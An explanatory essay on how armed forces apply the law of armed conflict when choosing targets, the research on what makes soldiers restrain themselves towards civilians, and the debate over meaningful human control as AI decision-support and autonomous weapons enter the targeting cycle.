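# Military Restraint Towards Civilians and the Effect of Automated Target Identification

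## How armed forces decide whether a target may be attacked

International humanitarian law, or the law of armed conflict, limits what the parties to a war may do to each other and to people who take no part in the fighting. Applying its rules on attack depends mostly on people, who have to find out what a building is and who is inside it, weigh the harm that a bomb would do there, and call off the strike if the facts change. Armed forces divide this work among intelligence analysts, planners, lawyers and commanders in a staff process called targeting. Several armed forces now also use software that finds and ranks possible targets faster than a staff can examine them. Lawyers, officers and engineers disagree about whether the people in the process still exercise the judgement that the law assumes for particular duties and at particular steps.

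### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The main treaty on targeting is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and applies mainly to wars between states. Under the duty of distinction in Article 48, the parties to a conflict must at all times tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 bars attacks on civilians, who lose this protection only "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities".

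Article 52 sets a two-part test for objects. A building is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Because the test depends on current circumstances, a barracks that the army left a year ago may fail it, and a house may pass it while a headquarters occupies the cellar.

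An attack on a lawful target must also be proportionate. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause civilian death, injury or damage that would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The law therefore permits some incidental civilian deaths, within a limit that the treaty does not express as a number. Because the test compares expected harm with expected advantage, it depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, not on the final death toll.

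Article 57 adds precautions in attack, most of which apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". These people must do everything feasible to verify that the objective is military. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it, and they must abandon any attack they expect to cause excessive harm. If several objectives offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. The article also requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. An attack must be cancelled or suspended once it becomes apparent that the objective is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The article does not specify who must do this, so the duty applies to pilots as well as generals.

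Under Article 50(1) of the Protocol, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52(3) requires an attacker who is in doubt to presume that places that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship, are not being used for military action. Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers these presumptions, so it is unclear whether they apply when an analyst feels fairly sure or a program returns a score of 0.8.

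The Protocol came into force on 7 December 1978 and had 169 parties by April 2010, according to *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (International Committee of the Red Cross, 2010). Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* gives 175 as of June 2025. Some heavily armed states are not parties: the United States, Iran and Pakistan signed in 1977 but never ratified, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed.

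States outside the treaty still have its main duties under customary law, meaning rules that states follow because they regard them as law. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that also teaches the law of war, cites Rule 15 of the ICRC's study of customary law for the duty of precaution. Quéguiner's history of Article 57 notes that the drafters of the 1970s based their list of precautions on older treaties and customary rules. The customary status of the presumptions about doubt is more contested. States can also differ on details. In an earlier edition of its targeting doctrine, NATO (2016) recorded that the United States did not subscribe to the wording of a paragraph on choosing between targets of similar value. That paragraph said a commander should take the target with the least risk of collateral damage, which is close to what Article 57(3) requires.

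### The path of one building

In an invented case, two states are at war, and one side's coastal missile brigade is sinking merchant ships. Intelligence suggests that the brigade has moved its command post into the lower floors of a municipal building in a port town. The town's land registry still uses the top floor by day. A caretaker and his family sleep in rooms at the back, and there is a clinic across the road.

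The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US doctrine for targeting across the armed services, divides the work into six phases: the commander's objectives and guidance, target development and prioritisation, capabilities analysis, the commander's decision and force assignment, mission planning and execution, and combat assessment. NATO's *AJP-3.9* (November 2021) describes a very similar cycle. The phases overlap, and staffs return to earlier ones when the facts change.

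The process begins when the joint force commander, who leads all the services in the campaign, sets an objective, in this case that ships must be able to pass. The commander also issues guidance on which kinds of target have priority, what evidence counts as identification, and which officers may validate targets and approve the list of them. The guidance comes with a no-strike list and a restricted target list, which covers targets that forces may attack only under stated conditions. The clinic belongs on the no-strike list. A commander who thinks an attack in the town centre would be too dangerous for civilians can rule it out at this stage.

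Analysts in the air component then divide the missile force into launchers, radars, fuel, munitions and command posts, and ask which loss would weaken it most. They choose the command post. Radio intercepts and satellite images place it in the municipal building, so the component nominates the building. At this point the analysts need to state only its identification, location, function, significance and description, which NATO lists as its basic standards. The building goes on a candidate target list. NATO cautions that calling something a "target" does not mean that forces may lawfully attack it, and a legal assessment must come before any engagement. The component's own intelligence chief can send the nomination back.

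If the nomination survives, it goes into a target database as an electronic folder. US regional commands keep such databases in peacetime, and in this case the address already has an entry from six years ago, when the navy stored spare parts there. The entry seems to support the nomination, which is a hazard because it predates the land registry. Whoever maintains the folder must know the date of each item in it, and can hold back an entry that nobody has updated.

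Vetting is a check on that intelligence, ideally by people who did not make the original case. In the US system, according to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*, those who must approve a target include the CIA, the National Security Agency and two other intelligence agencies. Before vetting, the folder must contain at least minimal entries on collateral damage and on the intelligence that a strike would gain or lose. Bombing a command post, for example, ends the chance to intercept its messages. For the municipal building, a vetting analyst would ask how old the images are, whether a second source supports the intercepts, and who else uses the place. The rule on doubt is especially important here because the building's normal use is civilian, and the evidence has to overcome that presumption. An agency that remains unconvinced can withhold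 its approval.

Validation is a separate check on whether attacking the target would still serve the commander's objectives, and whether the law and the rules of engagement (the force's own orders on when it may use violence) allow it. Once validated, the building can go on the joint target list or the restricted list. According to the US manual that governs these steps, poor diligence in target development could, in extreme cases, have "negative strategic repercussions" for the United States and its allies (reported in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, Aftergood, 2016).

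The next step is a collateral damage estimate, which NATO defines as an approximation of the casualties, damage or destruction that an operation may inadvertently cause. NATO refers its staffs to the US method. Van Hoofstat (2017) sets out five levels in slides on targeting practice. The distances on the slides shrink from 500 metres at level 1 to 200, 100 and 20 metres at levels 2 to 4, as the staff choose the weapon and how to use it. Level 5 is an estimate of casualties, used when the staff cannot rule out harm by distance alone. The sample target card, for an enemy headquarters, lists an estimate of 250 by day and 12 by night, a Mk-82 bomb, and the instruction "Night time attack only".

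Suppose the staff estimate that a strike on the municipal building would kill 40 civilians by day, when the registry is open, and 4 by night. To make this estimate, they had to know how the building would collapse, how far the blast would carry, and who comes and goes at which hour. The staff cannot forbid the strike, but their estimate can lead planners to change the bomb, the fuse or the hour, and it can move the decision to a more senior officer.

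The staff judge advocate, the commander's military lawyer, reads the folder and the estimate. In US doctrine this officer advises, and the commander decides. In the invented case, the lawyer would probably say that the enemy may have broken its duty under Article 58 to avoid, as far as feasible, placing military objectives in densely populated areas, but that under Article 51(8) such a breach does not release the attacker from its legal obligations towards civilians. The lawyer would probably add that an attack at noon would be hard to justify under Article 57, even if 40 deaths were not excessive, because an attack at night is feasible and would spare the registry's staff.

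The joint force commander, or an officer with delegated authority, decides whether to approve the attack. The component nominates the building again, for the prioritised list of targets that the force intends to engage, and a coordination board of staff and component representatives reviews the candidates. The approving officer has to know what the attack should achieve, how much civilian harm to expect and how good the evidence is, and usually learns this from a summary of other people's work. The officer can refuse, ask for more information, or set conditions such as the time of the attack or the type of bomb.

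The aircraft arrives at two in the morning. Its crew must know the aim point, the weapon and the conditions of the approval, and they may be the first people involved in the attack to see the building as it is that night. If families displaced by shelling in the next street are carrying bedding inside, the crew and their controller have a duty to suspend the attack.

Analysts then compare images from before and after the strike, judge whether the brigade has lost its command post, and may recommend another strike. Armed forces have traditionally put far more effort into measuring effects on the enemy than into measuring harm to civilians. Unless someone investigates, the estimate of four deaths may never be checked against the actual number.

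### Planned targets and targets of opportunity

All of this is deliberate targeting, which produces planned targets. Some are to be attacked at a fixed time, like the municipal building at two in the morning. Others are on call, meaning the staff have prepared the attack and wait for the target to appear, as they might for the brigade commander's car on a known road.

Dynamic targeting deals with targets left out of the current plan, usually within the 24 hours of operations already under way. A fuel depot may have been on the target list but not selected for attack until a change in the fighting made it urgent. Or a drone operator may see a previously unknown missile launcher pull into the yard of the municipal building while the registry upstairs is open. The staff then have only minutes to find, fix, track, target and engage it.

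The same legal rules apply in both cases, but less checking is feasible for a dynamic target. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the general standards of diligence are the same, but staffs may know a dynamic target in less detail before they strike it. They consider the target fully developed once they have enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements, which leaves much to the judgment of whoever is on duty. The joint force commander can also designate certain targets as time-sensitive, such as an enemy leader whom the force has just located, and knowingly accept a higher risk in attacking them. A staff may therefore strike the launcher without having had a chance to ask about its surroundings, even if it had weeks to ask about the caretaker's family.

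### Judgement and the cut-off number

Article 51(5)(b) requires a comparison between expected civilian harm and anticipated military advantage, but the two have no common unit. Nobody can say how many registry clerks equal a week of safe shipping, and the treaty does not define "excessive". The expected advantage is also uncertain, and reducing the harm can reduce it. If the brigade's officers sleep elsewhere, attacking the command post at night spares the clerks but also misses most of the people who run it. Lawyers therefore ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information reasonably available at the time. Two honest commanders can reach different conclusions, within limits.

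Armed forces nonetheless use numbers, and the best known is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which an officer must refer the decision to strike up the chain of command. US forces reportedly used a value of thirty during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and values as low as zero in other operations. By 2018 the Pentagon had dropped the term from its doctrine, although allied forces had adopted the practice.

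If the cut-off in the invented campaign were ten expected deaths, the air commander could approve the night attack on the municipal building, which is expected to kill 4 people. The daytime attack, expected to kill 40, would need approval from the joint force commander or the capital. The number of expected deaths does not by itself determine whether an attack is legal. Four deaths could be excessive if the building holds only two sentries and a switchboard at night, and forty might not be if the brigade were about to fire on a crowded ferry and a daytime attack were the only chance to prevent it.

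Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, regards the cut-off value as one instance of a long habit of turning legal and ethical judgements into thresholds and statistical models. She fears that officers will rely on the figure instead of reasoning about the harm. An officer who reads "4" against a limit of ten may feel that someone has already decided whether the harm is excessive. However, a cut-off also guarantees that senior people look at the worst cases, and it gives junior officers a clear reason to refuse to approve such a case alone. It protects civilians only if officers continue to ask whether the harm is excessive in cases below the limit.

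### Where software now enters

An AI decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or proposes targets or courses of action for a person who formally decides. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A UN expert group's draft text from November 2024, which Dorsey reproduces, defines lethal autonomous weapon systems in much the same way. Autonomous weapons need not contain AI, and some writers count landmines among them.

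Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, write that autonomous weapons are used only when a mission is carried out, whereas decision support systems can be used at nearly every stage of the targeting cycle. They add that the same system can serve as either. The US Patriot missile system, for example, has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to fire, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages the selected target by itself.

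In the municipal building example, software would have little role in setting the commander's objective, a use that Blanchard and Bruun consider more an aspiration than a reality. It could do more at the nomination stage, where a program could compare phone locations, vehicle movements and images across the whole coast and propose the building because its pattern resembles that of known command posts. Another program might rank the building above the fuel depot. Language models could suggest a munition, a use that one US company has already advertised, and better maps of nearby infrastructure could improve the collateral damage estimate. During the mission, software can track a moving target, and afterwards it can compare images to assess the damage. Software made for one use can also be turned to another. Project Maven, a US programme, began as a tool for analysing video, and *Designing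 Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) recounts how its operators came to use it for targeting.

People still do the vetting, give the legal advice and approve the targets, and Assaad and Dorsey insist that commanders remain responsible for verifying and validating targets whatever technology they use. But people reviewing a target that a program has proposed may show automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Suppose that the program proposed the municipal building because officers of the missile brigade visit it every week, and that they go there to register houses they have bought. With an autonomous weapon, this mistake could lead directly to an explosion, whereas with decision support, as Blanchard and Bruun point out, it does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. Several people could stop the strike, but until the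 aircraft arrives most of them are working from the same target folder.

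## What interviews, surveys and past wars show about restraint towards civilians

Suppose an analyst on the night shift doubts the evidence against the municipal building. The duty to verify the target does little good unless she speaks up, perhaps to a superior who wants the strike to go ahead. Whether she does will depend on her training, orders and colleagues, and on what she expects to happen to her afterwards. Most research on these influences concerns soldiers on the ground, and very little concerns the staffs who choose targets for aircraft. Even for soldiers, the evidence is limited. The Red Cross and other organisations train hundreds of thousands of soldiers and fighters in international humanitarian law (IHL) every year, but Bell (2024), in *Can IHL training influence military conduct in war?*, notes that little systematic quantitative research has examined whether the training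 changes attitudes or behaviour in battle.

### Two Red Cross studies

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has published two large studies of why fighters keep or break the rules. The first, *The Roots of Behaviour in War* (Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard, 2004), reviewed historical and psychological research and analysed three sets of questionnaires. The largest set came from a 1999 survey of some 15,000 civilians and combatants in 15 war zones. For the second set, around a hundred current and former combatants in each of four countries (Bosnia-Herzegovina, Colombia, the Republic of the Congo and Georgia) were asked about their knowledge of the law, their experience of war and their justifications for breaking the rules. The third set came from ICRC delegates who taught the law.

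Respondents in very different cultures agreed that war has limits and that fighters must not attack civilians. They agreed less when asked specific questions, such as whether a fighter may attack civilians who are helping the enemy. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard concluded that knowing a rule, approving of it and obeying it are separate, and that teaching the rule is not enough to make fighters obey it. Teaching can even backfire, because a fighter who already has excuses for his conduct can use his knowledge of the law to make them sound legitimate. The evidence on obedience is indirect, because the questionnaires recorded whether people said they intended to respect the rules, and nobody observed whether they did.

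Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard explained the gap using the psychologist Albert Bandura's idea of moral disengagement, in which people keep their moral standards but find ways not to apply them. A fighter may see himself as the real victim, point to the enemy's crimes, describe a killing as "dealing with a target", or think of the enemy as vermin. Military life makes this easier because members of a close group each feel less responsible for what the group does, and subordinates can pass responsibility up to whoever gave the order. Violations seemed to result less often from explicit orders to commit crimes than from tacit permission or the lack of any specific order to obey the law.

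Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard also thought that killing from a distance or on a computer screen bypasses the inhibition most people feel about killing at close range. They took this from earlier studies and did not test it. If they are right, targeting staff lack one of the restraints that soldiers at close range have.

They advised treating the law as a matter of orders and discipline, and spending less effort on the moral values behind it. They thought it was a mistake to regard a combatant as morally autonomous. People can stretch a value to fit the circumstances, which is harder to do with a legal rule because everyone can see the line it draws. Armed forces should therefore write the law into their doctrine, training and orders, and punish even minor breaches before worse ones come to seem normal.

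Fourteen years later the ICRC revisited this advice in *The Roots of Restraint in War* (Terry and McQuinn, 2018), which brought together new research on eight armed forces and groups, from national armies to cattle-keepers' militias in South Sudan. For the armies, Andrew Bell surveyed and interviewed 409 Australian and 1,030 Philippine soldiers. Some of his surveys were experiments in which soldiers read different versions of an invented situation, so he could measure how much each piece of information changed their answers.

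In one experiment, Australian soldiers had to advise their commander on whether to attack an important bomb-maker in a residential area, where civilian casualties were likely. Some read only this description. Others also read that the unit's legal officer thought the operation would violate the law, that most of the unit thought it unethical, or both. Officers responded more than other ranks did to the legal advice and the unit's opinion, and officers' support for the attack fell most when they read both. Another experiment, in both armies, varied the share of a soldier's peers who objected to an operation with heavy civilian casualties. Soldiers favoured restraint more as that share rose, but further increases had less effect once it passed half, so a unit may become more careful without every member being convinced.

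The main correction to the 2004 study concerns values. Soldiers in both armies told Bell that their unit's informal norms and the "army values" both forces teach influenced them more than the threat of punishment. The threat of punishment under their own military and domestic law, in turn, influenced them much more than punishment under "IHL". Terry and McQuinn distinguish three ways of adopting a norm. A soldier may follow it only while he expects reward or punishment, follow it because his group does, or regard it as part of who he is. They consider the last the most durable, particularly for small units far from a headquarters, where nobody is likely to catch an offender.

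The two studies disagree less than this suggests. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard accepted that behaviour based on conviction lasts longer than behaviour under constraint, but doubted that conviction would survive group pressure and an authority that soldiers regard as legitimate. Terry and McQuinn still want the law included in doctrine, training and discipline. The first study's respondents were combatants and former combatants from four countries damaged by war, while the second's were serving members of two organised armies that already promoted ethical values. A Philippine or Australian soldier who cites army values may be repeating what the army has taught him to say. Bell's experiments reduce this problem because each respondent saw only one version of the story, but answering a questionnaire is still much easier for a soldier than objecting during an operation.

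### Training, comrades and professional honour

How an army teaches the rules seems to matter as much as whether it teaches them. According to Terry and McQuinn, a mixture of briefings, discussion, case studies and field exercises worked best in the Australian and Philippine armies. In a week-long exercise at Australia's Royal Military College, instructors tried to draw cadets who were short of food and sleep into simulated unlawful acts, and many went along. The cadets were shocked when they later heard anonymised recordings of themselves, and said the experience had taught them more than anything else about the need for firm moral standards before combat. The college has since made training under such pressure part of its ethics programme.

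Soldiers also trusted instructors who had faced such dilemmas on operations and could explain their choices. They generally rated military legal officers poorly as trainers because they saw them as generalists from higher headquarters with no combat experience. Yet Australian officers became less willing to attack when they read that a legal officer had advised against it. A legal officer may therefore do more good by advising on a particular strike than by training soldiers, provided the commander asks for advice and the legal officer feels free to give it.

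Junior soldiers take their example mainly from the corporals and sergeants who lead them directly. The military writer David Kilcullen told the ICRC's researchers that a unit leader should restate the limits as soon as possible after a unit member dies or is injured, and that a debriefing by an army psychologist does not have the same effect. But loyalty to comrades can work against the rules. Australia held eleven formal investigations into hazing and other abuse in its forces between 1971 and 2009, and new cases continued to appear. Soldiers who protect each other from an inquiry into bullying may well do the same after a civilian has died.

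Bell's research on the US Army provides the evidence closest to actual conduct. Using conflict data from Iraq and Afghanistan, he found that units whose officers had more intensive training in norms of restraint used less violence against civilians, even after he controlled for the officers' ability as combat leaders. Armies do not assign this training at random, so the officers may have differed in ways the data do not capture. Still, he compared units of one army in the same wars, which rules out many other explanations.

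In *Obeying Orders* (1999), the legal scholar Mark Osiel offered a theory of why such training might work. Many legal systems expect a soldier to disobey an order only if it is manifestly illegal. Osiel argued that this rule covers obvious atrocities but gives little help where an act's legality depends on circumstances, as it usually does when soldiers have to judge who is a civilian. He wanted armies to rely more on officers' practical judgement and professional ideals. An officer with such ideals holds back because he would think less of himself otherwise, whether or not a court would convict him. In *This is who we are*, Trew (2025) similarly starts from the idea that people have many motives for complying with the same law, and explores what warrior codes can still contribute.

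In *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, published by Air & Space Forces Magazine, the retired US general Houston Cantwell describes a decision not to bomb. In 2010 he and another F-16 pilot were escorting an Army convoy in Afghanistan when it came under fire from four directions as it entered a town. The rules of engagement allowed them to bomb the buildings the fire was coming from, but they decided not to because their 500-pound bombs would also have destroyed the neighbouring houses. Fifteen minutes later an AC-130 gunship arrived and took out the firing positions. Cantwell attributes the decision to American values, but the circumstances also made it easier, because he could see that nobody in the convoy was dying and a better weapon was on its way. His account does not show what he would have done if the vehicles had been exploding.

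Honour can fail as a safeguard for civilians because soldiers may put their obligations to each other before those to strangers. A soldier who thinks it dishonourable to harm a civilian may think it just as dishonourable to report a friend who has done so.

### What happened to the norm in Iraq

In 2006 a mental health advisory team asked American troops in Iraq about these loyalties. The commanding general there had requested a report on his troops' mental health, published as the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). It was the fourth in a series and the first to cover battlefield ethics. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*, the team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in August and September, and also held interviews and focus groups.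 It deliberately chose units with heavy exposure to combat, so the results do not describe the average American serving in Iraq.

Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, Maine's Sun Journal reported when the Pentagon released the findings. Forty-one per cent of soldiers and 44 per cent of marines considered torture acceptable if it would save a comrade's life. The first statement referred to "all noncombatants", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*. Some of those who disagreed may have been thinking of villagers whom they suspected of helping to plant bombs. That would not make the result much better, because the law makes no exception for civilians who are merely under suspicion.

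*Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, a medical study by Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), gives figures on conduct and compares soldiers' answers from 2006 with those from a similar survey the following year.

| Soldiers in Iraq who reported or agreed that they | 2006 (1,320 soldiers) | 2007 (2,195 soldiers) |
|---|---|---|
| had insulted or cursed non-combatants to their faces | 37% | 34% |
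| had damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily | 13% | 14% |
| had hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6% | 6% |
| served with people who ignored the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission | 6% | 5% |
| would report a unit member for mistreating a non-combatant | 36% | 34% |
| would report a unit member for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 44% | 41% |
| would report a unit member for violating the rules of engagement | 36% | 35% |

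Most soldiers did not admit to any physical abuse. More worryingly, fewer than half said, even anonymously, that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person. Some of the others may have been undecided rather than intending to conceal a crime. Even so, an army that relies on its members to report violations cannot expect to hear of all of them.

The strain of the war explains part of this. Soldiers had been deployed for nine months on average, but only 5 per cent had taken rest leave within the theatre, according to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*. Warner and colleagues later surveyed a single brigade and found that the frequency and intensity of combat predicted unethical behaviour better than anything else they measured. Post-traumatic stress disorder did not predict it once they accounted for combat. Muñoz-Rojas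 and Frésard had likewise concluded that most violations are not committed by sick or sadistic individuals.

The survey led to new training. Clark, a Marine major who wrote a thesis on the subject, thought the Marine Corps' teaching of combat ethics had stagnated before 2006, and the Corps renewed it in 2007. An Army division in Iraq developed its own programme late that year, after the second survey had shown no real improvement. Soldiers had complained about slide presentations and asked to hear from their own leaders, so each commander led a discussion of 60 to 90 minutes with his immediate subordinates, who then did the same with theirs. The discussions used clips from war films, including a scene in *Platoon* in which soldiers search a village after a battle and one in *Black Hawk Down* in which a soldier has to decide whether a child is a combatant.

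Warner and colleagues compared 397 soldiers surveyed before the training with 421 from the same brigade surveyed about three months after it. The share reporting unnecessary damage to property fell from 13.6 to 5.0 per cent, and the share willing to report a unit member for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 per cent. These are large changes for a short session. However, the figures are all self-reported, and the second group had recently been taught which answers were right. The study also had no untrained brigade for comparison, and the fighting may have changed between the two surveys. Even if the whole improvement was real, about four in ten soldiers surveyed after the training did not say they would report the mistreatment.

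### Reciprocity, desperation and routine

All of this research concerns causes of restraint within armed forces. Several political scientists look for causes outside them, and if they are right, training and honour have less influence than soldiers believe.

James Morrow, in *Order within Anarchy* (2014), treats the laws of war as shared expectations between enemies. A state complies because it expects the other side to comply and fears retaliation in kind for violations. He compared the conduct of states in twentieth-century wars and found that reciprocity worked better when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty. Reciprocity was less effective at protecting civilians than at limiting the use of chemical weapons. A government can decide centrally whether to use gas, but individual soldiers can mistreat civilians against its wishes, and the enemy cannot easily tell whether such abuse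 is government policy.

Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard constantly heard fighters use reciprocity to excuse violations, although Article 51(8) rules out that argument. Terry and McQuinn call persistent violations by the other side a major obstacle to restraint. In *The End of Reciprocity* (2009), which deals with the American fight against terrorist groups that showed no restraint in return, Osiel again based the case for restraint largely on the honour of the professional soldier.

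Self-interest can also produce restraint, even without a sense of honour. In a war against insurgents, an army that kills civilians may lose the support it is fighting for. Terry and McQuinn cite a survey experiment in Afghanistan, by Jason Lyall and two colleagues, which found that harm by the NATO-led force increased support for the Taliban, but harm by the Taliban did not increase support for the NATO-led force. Such results give commanders a practical reason to demand more care than the law requires. That reason disappears in a war where the opinions of people near the target don't affect who wins.

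Alexander Downes gives a bleaker account in *Targeting Civilians in War* (2008). He argues that governments, including democracies, deliberately attack civilians when a war becomes a stalemate with heavy losses and they are desperate to win or to limit their own casualties, or when they want to seize territory and remove the people who live there. If he is right, the important decision is made far above the soldier, and a disciplined army will carry it out. The Colombian part of the second Red Cross study supports the point about discipline. The FARC-EP, the more centralised of two guerrilla movements, forbade rape on pain of death, and the available data suggest that its members seldom committed it. Yet even allowing for its larger size, it carried out seven times as many massacres of civilians as its rival, the ELN. Its leaders ordered most of its violence, and they enforced those orders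 through the same controls that suppressed rape.

In *Accountability for Killing* (2013), Neta Crawford examines unintended deaths in the American wars after 2001. She distinguishes real accidents from what she calls systemic collateral damage, meaning deaths that follow predictably from an armed force's rules of engagement, choice of weapons and procedures. Each strike may be lawful, and everyone involved may have followed the rules. But if the rules accept a few expected deaths per strike, and the force carries out thousands of strikes, the total is foreseeable, and people in the organisation come to regard it as normal. Crawford therefore assigns much of the moral responsibility to the organisation and to the officials who could change its rules. A survey of soldiers' attitudes would not detect this problem, because every soldier could give the right answers.

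These explanations mostly apply at different levels. Desperation may explain why a government bombs cities, and reciprocity why it does not use gas. Neither explains Bell's finding that units of the same army, fighting the same enemies under the same government, treated civilians differently. Training and example probably make a difference within the limits that policy sets. Crawford's argument is the most relevant to targeting staffs, who work through procedures and seldom see the people affected. It also suggests that an armed force could give someone the job of noticing civilian deaths that procedures might otherwise make routine.

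### Civilian harm mitigation, built up and cut back

In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. The next year, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved an action plan for civilian harm mitigation, which means staff and procedures that forecast, reduce, record and respond to harm to civilians. The plan continued work begun under three of his predecessors. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* counts eleven objectives in it, from executive leadership to data management. The plan included a review of how the services train imagery analysts, as well as training against cognitive biases such as confirmation bias, the habit of giving more weight to evidence that fits what one already believes.

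The specialists who joined commands under this policy mapped the civilian surroundings of a target, assessed who might be there and developed options for a lower-risk strike, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. Busy targeting staffs can easily leave out this work. In the port town, such a specialist might have known about the land registry and the caretaker. Austin presented the policy as part of military excellence, arguing that the professionalism needed to protect civilians also makes a force effective.

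David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the war in Afghanistan, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that restrictions on strikes had made the United States miss a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and asked how many people had died as a result. Planners of the 2015 campaign against Islamic State in Syria told him that approval for a target could take more than 45 days. He thought procedures that suit a few strikes a day would not work in a war with China, where there would be thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day. A defence official who spoke to the magazine anonymously replied, in effect, that speed is the problem because it increases the risk to civilians.

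Deptula is right that delay can lead to deaths, although nobody can count the lives that a different decision would have saved. His case about China is weaker. His example is a commander in a deeply buried bunker with no civilians nearby, where he says collateral damage would not be an issue. But a large war would also involve ports, railways, power stations and headquarters in cities, where a staff would have more need of someone who knows the civilian surroundings.

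After the administration changed in 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of the mitigation teams. Unnamed officials with direct knowledge told the Los Angeles Times that the Pentagon had cut staff across several teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20, and that the team at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had shrunk from ten people to one. The administration also sought to close the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which develops training and doctrine, but an official said that Congress would have to repeal the law requiring the centre. No mitigation specialist reviewed the school at Minab, in southern Iran, before American missiles hit it in February 2026, though the officials could not say whether a review would have prevented the strike.

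In February 2025 Hegseth also dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. He said publicly that they were not well suited to the job, and that he did not want lawyers to be roadblocks to the president's orders. A defense secretary is entitled to choose advisers he trusts, and the dismissals did not change the law or remove the lawyers who serve on targeting staffs. But those lawyers saw their most senior colleagues dismissed and heard Hegseth's reasons. Their advice to commanders is confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether they have since become more cautious about objecting.

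### What restraint needs from people

The research suggests that restraint in targeting depends on four conditions. The people involved must know who is at the target, have time to question the decision, and be in a position to refuse, and at least one of them must be accountable for the result.

Good character does not protect civilians if the attacker doesn't know they are there. Even an honourable pilot will bomb a municipal building at night if nobody has found out that a family sleeps at the back. Soldiers in a village can look at the people in front of them, but a targeting staff knows only what someone has put in the target folder. A blank entry may mean either that no civilians are present or that nobody has checked.

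Soldiers need time and some rest to question what they are doing. Cantwell had a quarter of an hour to see that the convoy was surviving. The Australian cadets who joined in simulated crimes knew the rules, but they were hungry and exhausted. An officer who has to approve a hundred targets before dawn may be similarly tired by the sixtieth and fail to hesitate, even if each folder contains a reason to.

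The analyst on the night shift also needs more than a formal right to refuse. She has to believe that her superior will listen and that her career will survive. The experiments with Australian and Philippine soldiers suggest that she is in a better position to refuse if colleagues share her doubts. It also helps if a lawyer is prepared to put the same doubts in writing. She is in a worse position in a unit where people regard an objection as disloyalty.

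Finally, someone must answer for the attack, both to the victims and within the armed force. When responsibility is spread over a group or passed up a hierarchy, each person can sincerely feel that the decision was somebody else's. In Crawford's cases nobody broke a rule, so there is no one to punish, and the officials who wrote the procedure have to account for it. An investigator must be able to find out what each person who handled the folder knew and decided, and a commander must accept responsibility for the attack as a whole.

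## Arguments about human control and responsibility

An analyst who doubts a target and a commander who answers for the strike both need some control over what happens. It is less clear that they have it once software selects which buildings the analyst reviews. Philosophers, campaigners and lawyers disagree about how much control people need, and about who can fairly be blamed when they lack it. Most of them were thinking of autonomous weapons, so some of their arguments need adjusting for software that only proposes targets for an officer to approve or reject.

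### What makes human control meaningful

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British policy by the British campaign group Article 36. The group shares its name with the article of Additional Protocol I that requires states to review the legality of new weapons. The British government had promised that weapons would always remain under human control. Yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note said that moving from a drone that reports targets to one that fires on them without human approval was "only a small technical step" and could be entirely legal. Article 36 replied that a promise of human control was not enough on its own, because someone sets the parameters of even the most autonomous weapon.

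The group therefore asked for human control over each individual attack, with three requirements. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, the aims of the mission, the effects of the weapon and why any particular object has been suggested as a target. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The positive action gives a person little control without the information, and in a later briefing for British members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) stressed that control must involve more than pressing a button in response to a computer's prompt.

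As the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" spread, many people shortened it to "meaningful human control". UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, warned that speakers could then mean control over a weapon system, over its critical functions or over each attack. These differ, since a commander can decide when a weapon is switched on and where it flies without having any say in whom it hits.

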